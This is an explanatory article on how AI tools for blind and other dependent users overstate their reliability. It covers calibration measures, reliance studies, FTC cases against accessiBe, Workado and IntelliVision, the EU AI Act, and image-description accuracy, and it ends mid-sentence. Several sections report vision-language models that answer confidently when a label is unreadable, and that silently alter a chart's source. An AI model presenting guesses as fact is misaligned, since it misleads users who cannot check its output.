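# Overstated reliability in AI tools for disabled and other vulnerable users, and how to match claims to performance

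## What does it mean to overstate an AI tool's reliability, and why does it matter more to some users?

Many disabled people now use AI as assistive technology. Blind people photograph their post and food packets and hear a description. Deaf people read captions from speech recognition software. People in distress and students increasingly use chatbots and automated tutors. These tools do things that earlier software could not, but they also make mistakes, often ones the user has no good way to notice, and they can seem more reliable than they are for the person using them.

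A participant in a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), a US nonprofit, described one such mistake (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026, *Innovation for Access*). The participant asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of topical medication, and it answered "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The participant caught the error because a tube holds no tablets, and resolved to confirm such things with a human from then on.

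The participant was lucky that the answer was absurd, because the same sentence about a bottle of chewable tablets would have sounded like the label. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks as they used a description app built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. Some of the app's errors were of the kind that turns 100mg into 200mg, where nothing in the answer sounds wrong. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) gives a similar example, "6mg" read as "8mg".

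### Reliability, overclaims and dependent users

Reliability is how often a tool gives an acceptable result for given users, tasks and conditions, and it can vary widely when any of these change. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an older test of two reading aids, Microsoft's Seeing AI app and the OrCam camera, which recognised 100% of the words in printed material such as magazines but 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Both products have changed since, but a single percentage for either would have been little use to someone trying to read a pill bottle.

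An overclaim states or implies that a tool is more reliable than the evidence supports for its users and their tasks. A company can overclaim without lying. For example, it might test its product on sharp photographs taken by sighted people, report the result honestly, and then use that result to sell the product to blind people. This is an overclaim if the product is less accurate on the blurred and badly framed photographs that blind users may take.

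A dependent user is someone who relies on a tool for information or help and has little means of checking its output or replacing the tool. In *Playing telephone with generative models*, Elavsky and Bearfield (2025) say that a system creates "verification disability" when it gives people no adequate way to test its output. They use "disability" in the social-model sense, in which the environment, and not the person's body, creates the barrier. "Compelled reliance" follows when people have no reasonable alternative to trusting the output entirely. They add that this trust can be sensible. If a tool is mostly right, someone who distrusts all of its answers does worse overall than someone who trusts them all. General advice to be sceptical therefore gives a dependent user little help, because the hard part is knowing which answers to doubt.

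### Where the claim sits

A maker can state or imply reliability in advertising, technical documentation and the interface. The output's confident tone also implies reliability, whether or not anyone intended it to.

Be My Eyes shows how far apart these can be. Its app connects blind people with sighted volunteers and also contains an AI describer called Be My AI. The app store listing offers help with "Reading product labels". That list covers the volunteers as well as the AI, so it isn't false, though a reader could easily take it to mean that the AI will read a medicine bottle. The documentation is much stricter. On the support page Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI*, the company tells people not to use the AI for scanning medicines, reading dosages or other safety issues. The interface gives users a way to call a volunteer from inside the AI chat, and asks for another picture when the first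 one is poor. As product claims go, this is a careful set. (Hanuschock and Silverman do not name the tool in the tablet case, and there is no reason to think it was this one.)

An AI tool's output can overstate its reliability even when the advertising, documentation and interface are all accurate. Suppose someone who has never opened a support page photographs a label, and the answer comes back as a complete, grammatical sentence with a number in it and no sign of doubt. That wording implies the answer is reliable, and the user gets it while making a decision, long after seeing the advertisement. The app that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues tested did roughly this. It often declined to read text that it classed as sensitive, but it produced confident-sounding answers when the text was unreadable.

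Even a plain tone can have this effect. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities with only the opening words of a model's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and also when it was a plain phrase such as "The answer is". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. The models date from 2023, but the result is about how readers respond, and there is little reason to think that has changed. Readers take the absence of doubt for confidence, and models often leave doubt out, partly because the human raters who help train them rate hedged answers lower.

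In experiments with 301 US adults, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024).

### Measuring confidence against accuracy

Calibration is agreement between expressed confidence and actual accuracy: statements made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The usual measure of how far a system falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy inside each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

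ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the number of answers overall, accuracy_b is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and confidence_b is their average confidence. Take an invented label reader that gives 100 answers:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
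| High | 60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Low | 10 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The last column sums to an ECE of 0.11, so confidence differs from accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. Most of that comes from the high bin, where the user hears "95% sure" but the tool is right 80% of the time. The tool is slightly underconfident in the low bin, but the formula ignores the direction of a gap, so this adds to the error instead of offsetting the overconfidence elsewhere.

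ECE has known weaknesses. Its value depends on how many bins the tester chooses, and *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that a highly accurate system can score well by expressing uniformly high confidence. For example, a label reader that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence scores don't help the user identify which answers are wrong.

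For a dependent user, it matters at least as much whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, the internal probabilities of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, scored 0.75, while people who read the model's explanations scored 0.59. The probabilities contained a fair amount of information about where the model was likely to be wrong, but most of it was missing from the explanations.

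### Accepting right answers and accepting wrong ones

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting or not using a right one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the terms in much this way and adds that agreement with an AI is a poor measure of either. A tester needs to measure both how often a user accepts right answers and how often the same user accepts wrong ones. Ideally, these rates would be 100% and 0%. Someone who accepts every answer scores 100% on both, and someone who rejects every answer scores 0% on both. A blanket warning that makes every answer seem doubtful may well lower both rates, and a tester who looked only at wrong answers would count that as a success.

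In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) measured both under-reliance and over-reliance. Twelve blind and low-vision people used an app at home to identify 15 grocery items, twice each. The app was right in 76% of trials on average, and it answered "Don't know" when its confidence was low. On average, participants accepted about 96% of the correct labels, which indicates little under-reliance, but they caught only about half of the wrong ones (0.49), which indicates a great deal of over-reliance. Some errors are hard to catch by touch, since a can of Coca-Cola feels the same as a can of Diet Coke. The sample was small, and the app ran an older and much simpler kind of model than today's image describers, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

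How often an AI tool misleads someone depends on both its error rate and the share of errors that person catches. Suppose a tool is wrong 5% of the time. A user who catches 90% of the errors believes a wrong answer in 0.5% of uses (5% × 10%), while a user who catches 50% believes one in 2.5% of uses (5% × 50%). At ten uses a day, the first user misses one error every twenty days and the second misses one every four days, even though the product and its published accuracy are the same. To give the second user the same protection as the first, the maker would have to cut the error rate from 5% to 1%.

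The share of errors a user catches can change, depending on how plausible the errors are and how carefully the user is still checking. One participant in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gradually stopped cross-checking answers as the tool kept giving accurate ones. A more accurate tool could therefore leave more errors unnoticed. If a tool's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but its user goes from catching 80% of errors to catching 50%, unnoticed errors rise from 2% of uses to 2.5%. How often this happens is an empirical question, but accuracy figures alone could not rule it out.

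### Severity and the lack of a fallback

An unnoticed error about the colour of a shirt is a nuisance, but one about a dose can put someone in hospital, so the rates above mean little without an estimate of the harm each error would do. Elavsky and Bearfield's argument that it is reasonable to trust a mostly correct system also depends on how severe the errors are. If a tool is right 95% of the time, believing every answer is better than refusing every answer only when a wrong answer does less than 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good (0.95 ÷ 0.05). That is easily true for shirt colours but probably not for doses.

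Blind users already seem to weigh the stakes when deciding whether to rely on an AI tool. In *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of how blind people use conversational image description, participants were confident in the tool when little was at stake but turned to sighted people for medication. For people who have that help, a doubtful answer means some lost time. Those who don't must either act on the answer or leave the text unread, which can lead to a missed dose or an unpaid bill. Asking for help can also mean giving up privacy. Be My Eyes advises people to take sensitive financial documents to a trusted friend or relative, which is reasonable, but that person then sees the documents.

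### Errors that leave something to inspect

Blind people have depended on imperfect software for decades. SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026), a blog essay, explains what is new about AI tools by comparing them with the screen reader, the program that turns on-screen text into speech or braille. A screen reader can mangle a surname, or announce an unlabelled control as just "button". But it converts text that already exists, and it makes the same mistake every time it reads the same text. The user can also go through a garbled word letter by letter to work out what it was.

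Conventional text recognition also often makes errors that users can correct. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people for *Misfitting With AI*. The interviewees were used to hearing "dot corn" for "dot com" and "Heetos" for "Cheetos", and corrected such errors almost without thinking. A generative model, by contrast, produces a plausible account of what an image probably contains. One interviewee tried Be My AI in a familiar bar and got a list that included brands the bar did not sell. Only someone who already knew what the bar stocked could have caught the error. Chen and colleagues add that the same model can answer differently from one run to the next when given the same image and question, which makes its behavior harder to learn than a screen reader's.

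The errors are plausible because a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, combines what is visible with what usually comes next in language. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) altered individual characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic text and gave the results to five such models and to traditional recognition software. All five models strayed further from the displayed text than the traditional systems did. Elavsky and Bearfield saw similar behavior when they asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a chart that credited its data to "EPF", a typo for EPI, the Economic Policy Institute. Both models corrected the typo without mentioning it. Later, when asked for a description for a blind person, both attributed the data to an "Economic Policy Foundation", which was not the source.

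Older software can also hide its source. For one person Alharbi and colleagues interviewed, Seeing AI turned "10/01" on a work document into a deadline of 1 October, when the date was 10 January, and did not give the original characters. Users need access to the original text, which a spoken answer from a generative model usually doesn't provide.

### Who is vulnerable

In the AFB survey, 21% of blind and low-vision users of AI descriptions reported a mistake that hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. But a diagnosis is only a crude guide to who can check an AI tool's output, because that also depends on the task. Alharbi and colleagues borrow the idea of "misfitting" from the disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, who argues that difficulty arises from how a person and an environment fit together, and not from the person alone. One of their interviewees tells beans from corn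 by shaking the can, and another knew by touch that a supposed ice pop was corn on the cob. Those checks worked well for those tasks, but neither would help with a dose printed on a flat label.

The same reasoning applies to people without disabilities. A sighted person who asks a model to translate a hospital letter is a dependent user for as long as the letter matters, if neither they nor anyone nearby can read the original language. A blind person may not be a dependent user while their partner is home to check the model's answers.

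## What happens when a company claims more than its AI can do?

Dependent users can seldom check a maker's claims themselves, so they need someone else to do it. In the United States this is mainly the job of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which can act against deceptive advertising under section 5 of the FTC Act. Between December 2024 and August 2025 it settled three cases against sellers of AI products whose errors often affect people other than the buyer.

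### accessiBe

accessiBe, an Israeli company founded in 2018, sells website owners a plug-in called accessWidget. It is an "overlay": the owner adds one line of code, and the software adjusts each page as a visitor uses it, without permanently changing the site underneath.

According to the FTC's *Complaint* against accessiBe, the company described its product as having two parts. A menu on the page lets visitors change text size, contrast and spacing, or stop animations. accessiBe said this covered about 30% of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the international standard for making web pages usable by disabled people. It said an AI process would handle the other 70% within 48 hours by making menus, forms and pop-ups work with a keyboard and a screen reader and writing descriptions for images. The process would then rescan the site every 24 hours to keep it compliant. The product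 cost $490 a year for a site with under 1,000 pages.

That was a very strong promise. WCAG has three levels, A, AA and AAA, and most laws and policies use AA, which includes everything in A. A site meets the standard only if every element on it satisfies every relevant requirement, so one unlabelled button is enough to fail. To make "any website" compliant, accessWidget would have had to be close to perfect on every site.

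The FTC's examples are serious failures. A screen reader would have described pictures of filet mignon and bison as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate" or "gluten-free item". A reservation form trapped keyboard users in one month of its calendar. A mortgage calculator gave the word "text" instead of a 20% down payment, and a five-star rating was identified as a "previous" button. On one menu, the dessert tab registered as selected while the page showed appetizers. A blind visitor who hears a string like "Img_7885" can at least tell that the description is missing, but one who hears "brown bread" has no warning that it is wrong.

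The FTC alleged such failures "in a number of instances" but did not say how many sites it tested or what share failed. The complaint is therefore good evidence against accessiBe's claim that accessWidget made every site compliant, but it provides little evidence of how much the tool helps or harms visitors to a typical site. The most damaging allegation is that accessiBe's own testers found errors on nearly all the sites they checked by hand.

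accessWidget also left PDFs, audio, video and several other kinds of content alone unless the owner bought additional services, and it did nothing on outside domains such as a separate checkout page. The FTC alleged that accessiBe mentioned these limits, where it mentioned them at all, in its terms of service, blog posts and minor pages of its website.

A site owner looking for an independent opinion might have found a review that accessiBe had paid for. The company paid Webdesigner Depot $1,900 for a 2020 "review", which it approved before publication, and $850 for another on uxplanet.org. In some cases accessiBe or its agents asked publishers to leave out the word "sponsored". The company also hired a marketing firm to produce more such articles and push criticism down in Google's results.

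accessiBe settled in January 2025 and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC made the order final that April, by a vote of 3–0. Under the terms in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, accessiBe had to pay $1 million, which the agency may use to compensate customers. The company may go on selling accessWidget. But it may not claim that its automated products can make any website WCAG-compliant, or keep it compliant as content changes, unless it holds competent and reliable evidence, and the same condition covers every other claim about how well they perform. It may not present paid reviews as independent, and it must disclose any ties to endorsers close to the endorsement. Before taking a customer's money, it has to explain that the product won't fix third-party domains. The order lasts 20 years, and at the time of the settlement the FTC put the civil penalty at up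 to $51,744 per violation.

Roselli (2025), an accessibility specialist who has criticised accessiBe since 2020, called the $1 million payment a pittance in *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*. He compared it with the company's reported 2024 revenue of $51.3 million, of which it is about 2%, and argued that rival overlay companies could treat such a sum as a cost of doing business. Accessible Web, a competitor, asked for a larger payment during the comment period, but the FTC (2025) declined, pointing to the restrictions on future claims.

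In *Our response to the FTC settlement*, accessiBe disputes the allegations, describing them as largely based on outdated information from 2019 to 2022. It also says that it could not reproduce many of the alleged errors, even with outside experts, and that the FTC may have used flawed testing methods. These objections may have some merit, but websites change all the time, so a failure to reproduce an old error proves little either way. The response doesn't mention what accessiBe's own testers allegedly found. It also describes the dispute as one about endorsements and "caveats regarding WCAG conformance claims", although the FTC's first count was that the central claim was false or unsubstantiated.

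accessiBe's current wording is more careful. It now advertises accessWidget as "supporting" WCAG conformance, and it sells manual audits for what automation can't do.

### Which WCAG requirements software can check

Some WCAG requirements concern facts about a page's code or colours, which a program can test. Others concern meaning, or whether a person can get something done. Many have a part of each:

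| Element | What software can check | What needs human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Whether a description exists, and whether it looks like a file name | Whether it conveys what the image conveys |
| Form field | Whether it has a label | Whether the label tells people what to enter |
| Heading | Whether the levels run in order | Whether the heading describes what follows |
| Video | Whether it has a caption track | Whether the captions match the speech |
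| Booking form | Whether the keyboard can reach each control | Whether someone can complete a booking without a mouse |

"Brown bread on white ceramic plate" passes the check in the middle column. It exists, and it doesn't look like a file name.

WebAIM (2019), an accessibility group at Utah State University, estimated that software could detect only around 25% of possible WCAG failures. The HTTP Archive, which tracks how websites are built, cites a UK government comparison in which every popular tool found fewer than half of the errors. These figures are for checkers that follow fixed rules. A current vision-language model could compare the picture with its description and probably notice that a steak is not bread, so the share that software can check has very likely grown. But the audit would then include the model's own mistakes, which someone would have to measure.

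WebAIM runs its automated checker, WAVE, on the home pages of the top million websites every year. Its 2026 report, quoted in Accesibilidad en la Web's *Resultados del estudio The WebAIM Million 2026* (2026), found detectable WCAG failures on 95.9% of them, up from 94.8% the year before. Because WAVE misses many failures, WebAIM concluded that fewer than 4.1% of the pages fully conform. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* reports an average of 56.1 detected errors per page, up from 51. The share of pages with detectable failures has changed little since 2019, when it was 97.8%, according to Ott's *This, Still Not for Everyone* (2026).

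Almost every site owner therefore has a problem to fix, which helps to explain why a cheap automatic fix sells. This is also relevant to the allegations against accessiBe, because a site with accessWidget and a dozen errors may be no worse than other sites. But its owner has paid for the product and been told that the work is done. An owner who runs a free checker, gets a clean result and announces that the site is accessible makes a smaller version of the same mistake. Software can at least handle many of the easy errors. WebAIM (2025) found that six types, including low contrast, missing image descriptions and unlabelled form fields, made up 96% of the errors it detected.

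### Workado

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a detector that labels text as human-written or AI-generated. It advertised the tool as 98% accurate and said it had developed the tool using blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other material. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), however, the underlying model had been trained to work well only on academic writing, while Workado's users submitted marketing copy. On non-academic AI-generated text, the model was correct about 53% of the time.

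Workado hadn't built or trained this model. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities*, citing the complaint, reports that the company took it from Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, and that the 53% figure came from the developers' own test data. So the model's developers had already measured the weakness that Workado's advertising left out.

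An FTC official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". The figure doesn't quite show that, because it covers only AI-generated text. Suppose a detector is tested on 100 AI texts and 100 human ones, and it catches 53 of the AI texts. If it wrongly flags one human text, it gets 152 of the 200 right, or 76%, and nearly all its flags are correct. If it wrongly flags 50, it gets only 103 right, and about half its flags are wrong. The two cases differ in the false positive rate, the share of negative cases (here, human-written texts) that a detector wrongly flags. The FTC's figure leaves out this rate, which matters most to a student whose essay has been flagged.

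The final order dates from 28 August 2025 and involved no payment, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado must have current evidence each time it makes a claim about how well its detectors work. Since new language models keep changing what AI text looks like, that probably means repeated testing. Workado did not formally acknowledge wrongdoing, and Law360 could not reach it for comment for *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims*. The closest thing to a reply is a letter that the FTC drafted for Workado to send to its customers: "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims."

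### IntelliVision

IntelliVision, a California company, sold face recognition software to manufacturers, who built it into products such as a home security system that people unlock with their faces. Its website advertised "Zero gender or racial bias" and training on "millions of faces". The FTC's *Complaint* against IntelliVision alleged that the training images came from about 100,000 people, and that the company had used software to make multiple variants of those images.

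Public test results also contradicted the advertising. IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body that tests face recognition, in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The company had told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market, but in December 2023 its algorithms were outside NIST's top 100 for recognising the same person twice. The FTC did not give the size of the differences between groups. NIST has found such differences in many companies' algorithms, and a small one might matter little to someone unlocking a panel at home, but IntelliVision had claimed that there were none. The company settled, so no court tested the allegations. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reported the final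 order on 14 January 2025.

### One population's result, sold as a general property

All three companies made claims broader than their evidence supported. Workado is the clearest example, because it sold a model suited to academic writing as accurate on every kind of text. IntelliVision went wrong a step earlier, by treating varied training data as proof of equal performance, which only a test on each group could show. accessiBe fits the pattern more loosely. Software can repair some elements on some pages, but the company promised the same for every element on any site.

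Buyers instead need subgroup performance, which is accuracy measured separately for one group of users or one kind of input. An average can hide it. In an invented test set, 90% of the texts are academic, and the detector gets 98% of those right but only 53% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 93.5% (0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 53), which would badly mislead a customer who writes marketing copy. Blind users' photographs or deaf speakers' voices may well make up less than 10% of a general test set, in which case poor accuracy on them would lower the average even less.

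### Substantiation

Substantiation is the evidence a seller must have before making a factual claim about a product. In the accessiBe order, the FTC defined competent and reliable evidence as tests, studies or other evidence based on professional expertise. Qualified people must have conducted and evaluated it objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. There must also be enough of it, by the field's standards, to show that the claim is true in light of all the relevant evidence, including any that contradicts the claim.

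The seller must have this evidence when it makes the claim, so the FTC doesn't need to prove that a product fails. In all three cases, it alleged that claims were false or misleading, or that the company lacked adequate support for them when it made them. A seller who claims 98% based on a guess breaks the rule even if the figure turns out to be right. This rule suits products for dependent users well because it makes the seller, who is able to test the product, responsible for testing it.

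The rule only requires evidence as strong as the claim, so a company can comply by claiming less. For example, it can replace "makes any website compliant", which is easy to disprove, with "supports conformance", which isn't. The new wording is more honest, but it leaves a site owner with very little idea of what the product does.

### What the FTC will and won't pursue in 2026

The accessiBe settlement came in the last weeks of the Biden administration, and Roselli wondered whether the next administration would have the will to enforce it. That administration has mostly continued to pursue this kind of case. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), by a lawyer at the firm Holland & Knight, describes a "dual approach" in which the FTC has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about their capabilities.

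The FTC's clearest retreat was in its case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the tool gave users the means to produce fake consumer reviews, and Rytr agreed to stop offering a review-writing service. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to revisit any order that unduly burdened AI innovation, and in December 2025 the agency set the Rytr order aside. The FTC no longer accepts that a generative tool is unlawful merely because someone might use it to deceive.

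Cases over companies' claims have continued. The Workado order became final under the new leadership, and DiResta lists several other cases, including an $18 million judgment against Air AI and its operators over promises to entrepreneurs. Most of these cases concern customers who lost money, which is a different kind of harm from a blind person hearing the wrong dose.

A policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026 comes closer. As DiResta summarises it, a wrong output doesn't by itself raise a legal issue, but a company may deceive people if it misrepresents how likely wrong outputs are, or if the errors come from a design choice that puts an undisclosed aim ahead of accuracy. A company can change what users expect by disclosing its aims clearly, rather than burying them in the terms of service. In principle, an app that answers in the same assured tone whether or not it could read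 the label might be misrepresenting the likelihood of error. This is a guess, because none of the cases DiResta describes depended on an output's tone.

### The EU AI Act

The FTC asks for evidence only after a company makes a claim, but the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some companies to measure and state accuracy even if they do not advertise it. Under Article 15, "high-risk" AI systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions for use must state that level and how the provider measured it. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover known circumstances that can affect accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for the specific groups of people the system is meant to be used on, which is close to a legal duty to report subgroup performance.

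The legal category "high-risk" covers fewer products than one might expect. It consists of AI in products that certain safety laws already regulate, such as many medical devices, and AI for a list of uses that includes grading students and watching for cheating in tests. Website overlays and general-purpose image describers are not on the list. It is unclear whether the list covers a detector that a teacher runs on homework.

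Article 5 applies more widely because it bans certain practices for any AI system. One is exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation so as to materially distort their behaviour, where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An inflated accuracy figure on a sales page would rarely meet that test, but a chatbot that exploited a disabled person's isolation to keep them paying might.

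Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. As adopted, the Act set Articles 13 and 15 to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so anyone relying on either article needs to check the Act's amended text for the date that applies to a given product.

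### When the person harmed is not the customer

US advertising law and the AI Act's rules on instructions both work mainly through the buyer. When the FTC announced the accessiBe settlement, its head of consumer protection said that companies "looking for help making their websites WCAG compliant" must be able to trust such products. The order provides for redress to purchasers and subscribers, but not to a blind visitor who couldn't finish a booking. Nobody has to warn that visitor about what the overlay fails to fix, either.

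This matters more because buyers often miss the failures that users notice. Most site owners don't use a screen reader, and many buy an overlay to avoid being sued, so the product can satisfy them while it fails their visitors. accessiBe advertises a rating of 4.7 stars on G2, a site where business customers review software. Even if that rating is genuine, it could be almost no evidence of blind people's experience.

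The disability-rights lawyer Lainey Feingold made a similar argument to the FTC, in a comment she republished in LFLegal's *Beware of AI Accessibility Promises* (2025). She had heard from many blind people that overlays had blocked them from websites, and she wrote that accessiBe's products interfere with the tools blind people already use. She also thought the false promise stopped businesses from repairing their sites properly, which would mean that overclaiming does harm even where the overlay itself does not.

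Disabled people in the US can and do sue site owners under disability law. Feingold cites UsableNet, a company that sells accessibility services, which counted more than a thousand businesses with an accessibility widget that faced lawsuits in 2024. accessiBe replies that no customer has lost a court case because accessWidget failed to support their site's accessibility. Both can be true, since UsableNet counted every vendor's widgets and a business that settles has not lost in court. The visitor's claim is against a small business that may itself have believed the advertising.

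Similarly, the AI Act's instructions for use go to the school, as the "deployer", and not to the student. A school that uses a listed high-risk system to help make decisions about students must tell them so, but this duty doesn't require it to tell them the error rate.

Rules about claims can still help people who aren't customers. A site owner who learns that accessWidget can't make a site compliant may spend the money on repairs instead. Anyone can complain to the FTC, and Haben Girma, a deafblind disability-rights lawyer, was among those who complained about accessiBe. The National Federation of the Blind commented on the proposed order, and the FTC acknowledged the harm it described but didn't change the text. One provision of the Workado order may be more useful to outsiders than any refund. It requires the company to describe the evidence for any claim about how well a detector works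 on its website within a day of making the claim. A student who isn't a customer could check that page to see whether anyone had tested the detector on writing like theirs.

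## How accurate are AI image descriptions when blind people take the photographs?

Most tests of image description use photographs taken by sighted people. Blind people's photographs are more often blurred, tilted or badly framed, and models do worse on them. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested four models on photographs of household products taken by blind and low-vision people. The best model identified 98% of the products in clean pictures, 75% in pictures with a quality problem, and 69% in pictures with several problems.

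### How a model turns a photograph into a description

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the basic design of a vision-language model, which combines pixels and text into one representation and uses a large language model to write the answer. An AI service first resizes the photograph to fit its limits, then divides it into small squares (28 by 28 pixels for current Claude models). The model's vision encoder turns each square into a list of numbers. The language model processes these numbers together with the user's question, gives every possible next word a probability, picks a likely one, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

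The model uses this same procedure whether it is reading a label or guessing. If the letters are sharp, the picture makes one word far more probable than the rest. If they are blurred, the picture rules out fewer words, so the model relies more on its general knowledge of what such packets usually say, but it still produces a word. It can answer that the label is illegible only if its training made that answer more probable than a product name.

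One of Garg and colleagues' photographs shows a 12-pack of Sprite Zero with the brand name cut off. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three models called it Pepsi Zero. In a badly framed photograph of Tide Pods detergent, GPT-4.1 and Gemini filled in the missing letters correctly. The same kind of guess produced both right and wrong answers, and the captions presented them all as fact.

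A model may answer a question about a photograph correctly without relying on the relevant part of the image. In *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People*, Azim, Borg and colleagues (2026) found that open models often answered questions about blind people's photographs correctly but failed to pick out the region that supported the answer. They caution that their method for locating regions was imperfect.

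Resizing can also erase small print before the model receives the picture. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) reports that a 12-megapixel photograph, 4,000 pixels wide, reaches Claude at 2,212 pixels. On test images of about that size, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed capital letters 6.5 pixels tall in the original to read half the codes. That is rarely a problem for a label held close to the camera. If the photograph spans 20 cm, each millimetre gets 20 pixels, so a 1.5 mm capital letter is 30 pixels tall. If it spans a two-metre noticeboard, the same letter is 3 pixels tall and probably lost. A participant in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues had a similar problem when her app identified flyers and a map on an office noticeboard but couldn't read them from where she stood.

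### The photographs blind people take

Much of the research uses VizWiz, a collection that began as an app through which blind people sent photographs and spoken questions to sighted helpers. *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (2026) lists nearly 33,000 samples. In the two portions with public labels, 27% and 32% of the questions could not be answered from the photograph. The problem may be worse for medicine packets. Garg and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which only 46% of 265 VizWiz photographs of medication packaging were legible.

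Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States in March 2025. All already used AI to describe images, and more than 80% had a degree, so they were probably more practised than most. Two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photograph was the hardest part, and 63% of the whole sample usually needed two or three attempts.

To help users take a usable photograph, Seeing AI beeps as a product or barcode comes into view, and Be My AI may ask for another picture. Opinions of the beeps were more often mixed or negative (27 people) than positive (14). Be My AI's feedback was received slightly better, with 26 positive comments and 21 mixed or negative ones. Only six of the 86 felt very or extremely confident that they knew why a photograph wasn't good enough, and one person wrote that "you have to tell someone how to fix it."

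### Accuracy on 1,859 product photographs

Garg and colleagues built their test from 23,431 VizWiz photographs that crowdworkers had captioned and checked for quality. They kept photographs that contained text and that at least three of five crowdworkers could describe, then searched these by hand for single, identifiable products. This left 729 clean photographs and 1,130 in which at least four crowdworkers had flagged a problem such as blur, bad framing or rotation. Two researchers rechecked rotation, counting a product as rotated if it was more than 45 degrees from upright.

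The researchers recorded each product's type, brand and variety, such as "soda, Sprite, zero". They gave all four models the same prompt and marked the 7,436 captions by hand, without knowing which model had written each one. To be marked correct, a caption had to get all three details right and contain no major made-up details.

| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
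|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quality problem | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Any quality problem | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| One problem | 460 | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| Several problems | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| Blur, framing and rotation together | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

GPT-4.1's error rate rose from 1.5% on clean photographs to 25% on flawed ones. Its results were fairly close to Llama's on clean photographs but 31 percentage points apart on flawed ones, so a buyer who saw only the clean-photograph results would underestimate the difference.

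The 98% and 75% scores don't show how accurate the descriptions would be in daily use. The marking was strict, and a caption that said "beans" without the variety counted as wrong even though it would mislead nobody. But the test left out photographs that most crowdworkers couldn't recognise, and real users take some photographs like that. The researchers also chose how many clean and flawed pictures to include, so GPT-4.1's combined score of 84% depends on that choice rather than on how often blind people's photographs come out well.

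The results also don't apply directly to products. Garg and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because Be My AI, Seeing AI and ChatGPT all used models of that class, but each app adds its own instructions and camera guidance. Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which 29% of the respondents used, run on a version of Llama. The researchers tested a compressed copy of Llama on their own computers, so the 44% result for Llama is only weak evidence about the glasses.

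### Which faults do the most damage

Faults often occur together, so Garg and colleagues used logistic regression to separate their effects. This method models the odds of a correct caption, meaning the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. For GPT-4.1 the result was approximately:

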